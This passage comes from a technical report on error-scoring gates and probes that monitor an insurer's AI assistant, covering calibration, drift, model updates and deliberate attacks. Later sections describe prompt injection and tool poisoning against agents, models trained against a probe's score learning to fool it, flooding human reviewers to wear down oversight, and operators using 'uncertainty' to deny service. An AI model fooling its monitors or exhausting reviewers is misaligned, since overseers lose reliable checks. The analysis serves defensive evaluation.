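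Averaging over ten tokens at a time and then taking the highest average makes it harder for a single odd token to raise an alarm, without letting the rest of the prompt dilute a suspicious passage. This method did nearly as well as training on long prompts, which took 22 times as much compute. Stacey and colleagues found that averaging over the whole answer transferred best, but their answers were far shorter.

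The thresholds were set on data with no long prompts, so these results also test whether a threshold chosen on short prompts works on long ones. An operator could instead set separate thresholds for different prompt lengths.

Kramár and colleagues also used a language model as a second check. The probe decided the clear cases, and Gemini judged prompts with scores between two thresholds. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. The approach assumes that unfamiliar inputs get middling scores. If a probe gave long attacks scores below the lower threshold, Gemini would not have checked them.

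### Noticing a change

An operator can watch for changes in the inputs, the scores or the errors. Input alarms compare new questions or hidden states with those in the calibration set. They need no labels, but they can go off when customers merely phrase their questions differently. They also miss changes in the right answer when the questions stay the same. For example, if the insurer extends a claims deadline, customers may ask about it in the same words as before.

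Score alarms track the share of answers flagged or the distribution of scores. They can miss a serious problem when two changes cancel out. Suppose the error rate doubles to 20% and the detection rate falls to 32.5%. The gate still flags 1,050 answers a day, 650 wrong and 400 right, but selective risk has risen to 15.1%.

Random audits measure the errors directly. With the insurer's usual selective risk of 4.5%, a reviewer who grades 60 released answers a day finds about 2.7 errors. An alarm set at eight or more errors in a day would go off by chance about once in 180 days. After the change described at the start of this section, the reviewer would find about 8.2 errors a day, and the alarm would have about a 93% chance of going off within three days. By then the gate would have released up to 3,600 wrong answers, so the insurer might also abstain on new kinds of question until it has tested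 them.

### Reweighting old labels

If the mix of questions changes but the gate works as before on each kind, the insurer can reweight its calibration set. Suppose 80% of the released answers in that set concern home insurance, with an error rate of 3%, and 20% concern travel, with an error rate of 10%. The selective risk is 4.4%. If half of released answers now concern travel, each calibration answer gets the weight

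w = new share / old share,

which is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for home insurance and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for travel. The weighted selective risk is 6.5%. The insurer can calculate this without any new labels and choose a stricter threshold if the result is too high.

Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because it relies more heavily on some answers than others. If the insurer starts with 300 released answers, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 192 equally weighted answers. If the insurer begins to sell pet insurance, weighting can't correct for the change, because the calibration set has no answers about pets. Questions without obvious categories need a second classifier to estimate the weights, and its mistakes add to the error in the final estimate.

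A different correction applies when errors become more common but the scores of right and wrong answers keep the same distributions. The insurer can then estimate the new error rate from the share of answers flagged, F:

error rate = (F − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05).

If the gate flags 16% of answers, the formula correctly gives an error rate of 20%. But it assumes that the detection rate is still 60%. In the example at the start of this section, the detection rate has fallen to 40% and the gate flags 12% of answers. The formula then gives an error rate of 12.7% and a selective risk of 5.8%, but the true figures are 20% and 13.6%.

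### Recalibrating on fresh labels

The insurer can avoid this assumption by grading a random sample of new answers, including released ones, and using the labels to refit Platt scaling and choose a new threshold. In Moon's experiments, a few hundred labels were enough for a useful correction. Thresholds with guarantees also need fresh examples, because their proofs assume that new questions are exchangeable with the calibration set.

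Recalibration can restore the target error rate, but it can't improve how well the score ranks answers. After errors double, the insurer could bring selective risk back to 4.5% by lowering the threshold. Coverage would then fall from 89.5% to about 68% if the score still ranks answers as well as before, or to about 46% if the AUROC has dropped to 0.84. An operator should therefore check the AUROC on the fresh labels before deciding whether a new threshold is enough or the probe needs new training data.

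### Falling back on output confidence

When a probe is unreliable, a gate can rely more on output confidence. Stacey and colleagues built a method that does this gradually, called Hybrid Back-Off. It first measures how far an answer's hidden state h is from the training data, using the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where μ is the average hidden state in training and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the states vary in each direction. A difference counts for less in directions where the training data already vary a lot.

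The method ranks this distance among those of the N training examples. If r is the rank, then R = r / (N + 1). The combined uncertainty is

u = (1 − w) × probe score + w × sequence score, where w is R + 0.5, up to a maximum of 1.

The method converts the probe score and sequence probability to ranks so that they share a scale. For an answer very close to the training data, it weights the two about equally. At R = 0.3, sequence probability gets 80% of the weight. Beyond the midpoint of the training distances, the method uses only sequence probability.

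On short answers from Llama, the prediction–rejection ratio was 0.66 on familiar data and 0.61 after training on the mixture, better than either signal alone. It was 0.57 in the three harder settings, exactly the same as for sequence probability, because the method had stopped using the probe.

The method assumes that output confidence works where the probe doesn't, which was not true for long answers. On those, the method lowered Llama's ratio on familiar data from 0.32 for the probe alone to 0.20, and the ratio stayed near zero under shift. The method also ranks each answer against the whole test set, so a live gate would need a stored sample of recent scores to rank against. The combined score is new, so it needs its own threshold.

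### Updating the model

A probe can also go out of date when the model changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested probes that monitor for safety problems. Quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory, left most of the probes largely intact. Fine-tuning a small number of added weights often made the probes worse, though some degraded much more than others.

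The size of the loss also depends on the model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2.5 3B to refuse harmful requests lowered the AUROC of standard probes by about 0.08 to 0.10. Quantization alone caused no comparable drop. The paper also tests probes that describe each hidden state by its similarity to a set of reference examples. One version lost an average of 0.012 AUROC or less in Qwen2.5 7B. Another degraded faster than standard probes in the 7B model, although it did better than they did in the 3B model.

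*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* finds that the information a probe reads usually survives fine-tuning but no longer lines up with the probe's weights. Developers can sometimes fix this without labels. For example, they can run the old and new models on the same questions, learn a map from the new hidden states to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the mapped states. *You Only Pass Once* uses a similar method to reconstruct the states that its own edits disturb. The first paper recommends retesting probes after any change to the weights, trying a repair without labels first, and retraining only the probes that still fail.

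Updating a model can also change which questions it gets wrong, which is a problem for an error predictor. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) studied this by applying confidence predictors saved from early in a model's training to later versions. The predictors were small sets of added weights that made the model output a confidence score, not probes. The researchers tested them on all questions and on a "contrast set" of questions that one later version answered correctly and another got wrong. A predictor based only on how hard a question looks can't distinguish the two versions.

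The table gives AUROCs for Olmo 3 7B on trivia.

| Confidence score | All questions | Contrast set |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the later versions | 0.890 | 0.795 |
| Trained on earlier versions | 0.880 | 0.748 |
| An earlier version's scores, reused unchanged | 0.839 | 0.500 |

Reusing the old scores without running the later model gives an AUROC of 0.839, because many of the same questions are hard for both versions. A good overall AUROC after an update is therefore weak evidence that the predictor tracks the new model's errors. The insurer should also test it on questions where the old and new assistants differ, such as those about a policy that the new one has just learned.

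Training one predictor on several versions of the model can help it focus on signals that persist across versions. With Marin 8B, this raised the contrast-set AUROC from 0.642 to 0.806, although the gains for the two Olmo models were small or absent. Predictors also transferred much better to later versions of a model than to earlier ones. A predictor trained when Olmo 3 7B was 10% of the way through training had an AUROC of 0.870 on the finished model, but one trained on the finished model scored 0.671 on the early version. An insurer that returns to an older model after a bad update should therefore also restore that model's predictor and threshold.

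If neither repair nor transfer works, the insurer has to fit a new probe. It can reuse its old questions, but it needs the new model's answers and hidden states, fresh grades for any answers that have changed, and a new threshold.

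## Deliberate pressure on the gate

The changes in the previous section can happen without anyone meaning to defeat the gate. But some people gain when a gate misfires, and they can choose their inputs or settings to make that happen. For the insurer, the main threats are:

| Who gains | How the gate misfires | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A customer who wants a wrong answer released, such as a promise that a policy covers flood damage | It misses an error | The insurer may have to honour the promise |
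| Someone who hides instructions in a document or tool result, such as a repair invoice | It lets the agent take a wrong action | The agent may send money before anyone notices |
| Someone who floods reviewers with false alarms | It flags many harmless cases | Real cases wait, or pass with little or no review |
| An operator who wants to avoid serving certain people | It flags right answers | Customers lose service without an open refusal that they could challenge |

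Ordinary test results are weak evidence of how the gate will perform in these cases. The insurer's gate catches 60% of errors on average, but a person who finds one kind of error that it always misses can exploit that gap repeatedly. The statistical guarantees described earlier also stop applying, because questions chosen for their effect on the gate are not exchangeable with the calibration set.

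### Tool errors under hostile inputs

An agent that reads emails, invoices and web pages may come across text written to mislead it. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, tested whether a probe trained on ordinary tool use can still detect wrong tool calls when the agent reads such text.

They ran three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on office, banking, travel and messaging tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark Gao also used. They tested four conditions: ordinary use, prompt injection (a malicious instruction hidden in data that the agent reads), and two other kinds of hostile input, system override and tool poisoning. A step counted as wrong if the agent's tool calls differed from the reference calls in number, order, tool or arguments.

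The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state just before the model wrote the call. The researchers trained it only on ordinary runs and tested it on tasks it hadn't been trained on. They compared it with three output signals: the average entropy of the model's token probabilities during the call, the average negative log-probability of the call's tokens, and self-consistency, which measures how many of four generated calls match the most common one. The table gives AUROCs.

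| Model | Condition | Probe | Entropy | Log-probability | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash 9B | Ordinary | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.723 | 0.650 |
| | Prompt injection | 0.676 | 0.723 | 0.725 | 0.650 |
| | System override | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.720 | 0.742 |
| | Tool poisoning | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.704 |
| | Prompt injection | 0.642 | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.750 |
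| | System override | 0.575 | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.645 |
| | Tool poisoning | 0.642 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.726 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Ordinary | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.677 |
| | Prompt injection | 0.702 | 0.763 | 0.759 | 0.718 |
| | System override | 0.431 | 0.758 | 0.744 | 0.730 |
| | Tool poisoning | 0.731 | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.673 |

In Qwen2.5 14B under system override, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.43, worse than guessing, while entropy's was still 0.76. The probe scored below both entropy and log-probability in all twelve rows, often by a small margin, and above self-consistency in four.

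Only six of the 72 differences were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. In all six, the probe did worse than a rival signal on Qwen2.5 14B under system override. The comparisons covered three models, four conditions, three rival signals and two measures (AUROC and average precision, which summarises precision across thresholds). A second analysis, which put a joint margin of error around all the differences, found 22 whose margins excluded zero.

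A test with 96 groups of tasks can miss sizeable gaps, so the other 66 results in the main analysis don't show that the signals are equally good. In Qwen2.5 7B, for example, entropy led the probe by 0.16 to 0.21 in every condition, but none of those leads was significant in the main analysis.

Hostile inputs explain only part of the probe's weakness, since it already did worse than entropy on ordinary tasks. Its training data covered only about 340 task steps per model, and the researchers mostly split these among separate probes for each step of a task. The probe also read the last layer at the end of the prompt, and both choices transferred poorly in Stacey and colleagues' tests. It had to predict the error before the model wrote the call, while the other signals were computed from the finished call. Predicting the error earlier helps little here, because a gate can wait for the finished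 call as long as it acts before the tool runs.

In 311 of the 4,147 steps tested, the model failed to make a call it should have made, so entropy and log-probability had no tokens to measure. The probe has an advantage here because it can still score those steps, but the comparison leaves them out.

Bhandari and Lingthep scored stored runs and did not test whether blocking flagged calls would help. The hostile inputs targeted the agent, not the gate, so entropy's steady results don't show that it would withstand a direct attack. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) found that altered inputs can reverse a confidence gate's ranking without changing the answer, leaving the system worse off than with no gate.

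### Training against the score

An error score can also stop working without an attacker, if a developer trains the model to lower it. Training can lower the score by making answers correct, or by changing the wording or hidden states so that the probe gives wrong answers low scores. The reward is the same for both, so the model may learn whichever is easier.

Suppose training the insurer's assistant this way cuts its errors from 1,000 a day to 900, but the gate now catches only 30% of them instead of 60%. The assistant is more accurate, but 630 errors a day reach customers instead of 400. The gate would have to catch more than about 56% of the 900 errors for fewer to reach customers than before.

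Picking the sampled answer with the lowest error score creates a milder version of the same problem. At the insurer's threshold, a wrong answer has a 40% chance of passing. If the assistant writes ten wrong answers to a hard question and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.6^10, or 99.4%. A threshold set using single answers is therefore too lenient for the lowest-scoring of ten answers.

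One safeguard is to compute the training score on a frozen copy of the original model. Prasad and colleagues did this but warned that further training might still defeat the safeguard. The copy processes the text that the trained model writes, so changes in the trained model's hidden states can't directly lower the score. The trained model can still learn wording that gets a low score from the copy.

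A developer can also keep a separate detector for evaluation and never use it to reward the model, choose between answers or decide which version to release. If scores from the probe used in training improve while the separate detector finds as many errors as before, the model may have learned to get better scores from that probe without making fewer errors. Two probes trained on the same labels and layer probably miss many of the same errors, so the separate detector should use different data and, ideally, a different method.

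Random audits are the final check. If the training score implies that the error rate has fallen from 10% to 4%, but auditors find that it is still about 9%, the score no longer measures error well.

### Flooding the reviewers

Any system that falls back on something slower or more expensive gives an attacker a reason to trigger the fallback. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) demonstrates such an attack on image classifiers that abstain unless a separate program can prove that small changes to the image would not alter the prediction. Tampering with 1% of the training data reduced the share of certifiable predictions by up to 95 percentage points. The remaining proofs were still valid, but most images would have gone to the fallback.

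The insurer's fallback is 15 reviewers who clear 900 cases a day. Suppose the gate's threshold adjusts so that it flags exactly 900 cases a day. Under the usual bell-curve assumption, reviewers then see 552 of the day's 1,000 errors, and the other 448 are released. If someone sends 450 extra questions a day that all get very high error scores, reviewers have time for only 450 real cases. The threshold rises, reviewers see 349 errors, and 651 are released. With a fixed threshold, the backlog would instead grow by 450 cases a day.

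Reviewers may also become less careful as they tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a person who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions. The simulated reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where n is the number of reviews so far and C is the number the reviewer can do before tiring. With C = 25, escalating all 125 test actions let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while escalating 64% of actions let through 42%.

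Turan then simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a series of harmless ones. If the gate escalates 88% of harmless actions, the reviewer begins to tire after about 28 harmless actions, and after 50 the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If the gate escalates only 26%, the reviewer begins to tire after about 96. But by about 250 harmless actions, the attack succeeds about 80% of the time against either gate.

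These results depend on an assumed fatigue curve, not measurements of people. The attack simulation also seems to assume that the gate always flags the malicious action, but a gate that escalates less often is less likely to flag it.

Another response is to have a language model clear false alarms before they reach people, as Zabolotnii and colleagues suggested for medical cases. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) provides some evidence from computer security. The models tested closed about 90% of false alarms, reducing them from 32.7 a day to about 3. But they also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the system had detected. When one model was allowed to close an alert only if it was confident and rated the risk below a limit, it caught 6 of the 17 attacks it had previously missed, but left 4.6 more false alarms open a day.

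OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, lists overwhelming human reviewers among the threats to AI agents. It recommends reviewing the riskiest cases first, limiting how often agents can request approval, and spreading work among reviewers. Reviewing the riskiest cases first helps little if an attacker can make harmless cases look risky.

### Using uncertainty as a pretext

An operator can also misuse its own gate. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to avoid some applicants. Rejecting them might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender labels their cases "uncertain" and sends them through a review process so burdensome that many applicants give up.

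An operator can train a classifier to be less confident about a chosen group without making it less accurate. In one test on loan data, the group made up about 2% of applicants. The classifier's accuracy for them was 93.6% before the change and 93.7% after it, so an audit of accuracy would not have detected the change.

A calibration audit can detect the change, because the classifier's accuracy exceeds its confidence. In the loan test, expected calibration error rose only from 0.009 to 0.029 because the group was small, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.11 at the confidence level the operator had targeted. An auditor should check each confidence level separately.

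Rabanser and colleagues designed such an audit for operators who want to keep their models secret. The auditor supplies test cases, and the operator uses a zero-knowledge proof to prove that the calibration error at every confidence level is within a limit. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that establishes a claim without revealing the information behind it. It prevents the operator from inventing the scores and keeps the model's weights hidden from the auditor.

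The audit's test cases must include enough people from the affected group, and a failed audit may only mean that the model is badly calibrated by accident. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the small loan classifier but 333 seconds for an image classifier, so it would be impractical for a language model with billions of parameters.

An operator could also pass the audit but misuse the threshold. At the insurer's earlier costs of $100 for a wrong answer and $12 for an abstention, a gate that can't escalate should abstain when the chance of error exceeds 12%. If the insurer sets the cost of an abstention at $2 for customers it would like to lose, the gate will abstain for them when the chance of error exceeds 2%, even if its scores are perfectly calibrated.

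An auditor therefore needs to see the thresholds and the costs used to set them, and to compare how often the gate withholds correct answers from different groups. If the rate is 5% overall but 30% for one group, the insurer should have to explain why. The reason may be innocent. For example, that group's questions may be harder, or the insurer may use separate thresholds to control each group's error rate, as Salem and colleagues do.

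### Defences and their assumptions

A second check is useful only if it fails on different inputs from the first. Suppose the insurer adds a signal that also catches 60% of wrong answers and flags 5% of right ones. If the two signals are independent, a day looks like this:

| | Both release | Signals disagree | Both flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 160 | 480 | 360 |
| Right answers | 8,122 | 855 | 23 |

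If the system withholds an answer whenever the signals disagree, 160 errors reach customers, compared with 400 under the original gate. If it releases those answers, 640 errors get through. If both signals miss exactly the same errors, adding the second prevents no further errors. Hostile text may well defeat two signals computed from the same input, so the second check should use something the attacker can't change, such as the insurer's own policy database.

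Withholding answers when signals disagree is the safer default against wrong answers, but the insurer would then withhold 1,718 answers a day, including 878 right ones, and its reviewers can clear only 900. This default is also reasonable only if waiting does little harm, which may be true for a payment but not for a customer who needs to know tonight whether a policy covers emergency surgery. An attacker can also disrupt the service by making the signals disagree.

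Limiting repeated queries makes it harder to keep rewording a question until a wrong answer passes the gate. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78% after three attempts and 92% after five. The insurer could send any rewording of a flagged question straight to a reviewer, although this would also affect honest customers who were unclear the first time.

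Such limits assume that the insurer knows who is asking. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper about patent offices, courts and other institutions open to any submitter, Naito (2026) argues that limits per person need identity checks, because people can otherwise create more accounts. Naito also proposes capping reviewers' hours to protect the quality of reviews, so that reviewers don't rush when the queue grows. The backlog still grows without limit if new work exceeds the cap on average. If demand keeps growing, hiring only delays this. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years.

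Keeping review capacity in reserve helps if the flood of alerts is no larger than the reserve. In *Two Can Play That Game*, Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated a security centre that could inspect 1,920 alerts an hour and had a reserve of 28,800 extra inspections over two weeks. A simulated attacker, who knew the size of the backlog and the remaining reserve, learned when to send extra alerts. When the attacker had no more extra alerts than the centre had extra inspections, the average wait never exceeded three hours in 500 runs. With 10% more alerts, the average wait exceeded the centre's four-hour limit in 22% of hours.

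The centre could call in its reserve analysts only in blocks of 60 inspections, so an attacker who sent alerts in batches of 30 made it waste much of the reserve. This pushed waits above four hours 12% of the time, even though the attacker had no more alerts than the reserve could cover. Training the scheduling system on examples of this attack fixed the problem.

The insurer could combine a reserve with limits per customer. If it held 150 reviews a day in reserve and allowed each verified customer three escalated questions a day, at least 50 customers would have to act together to exhaust the reserve.
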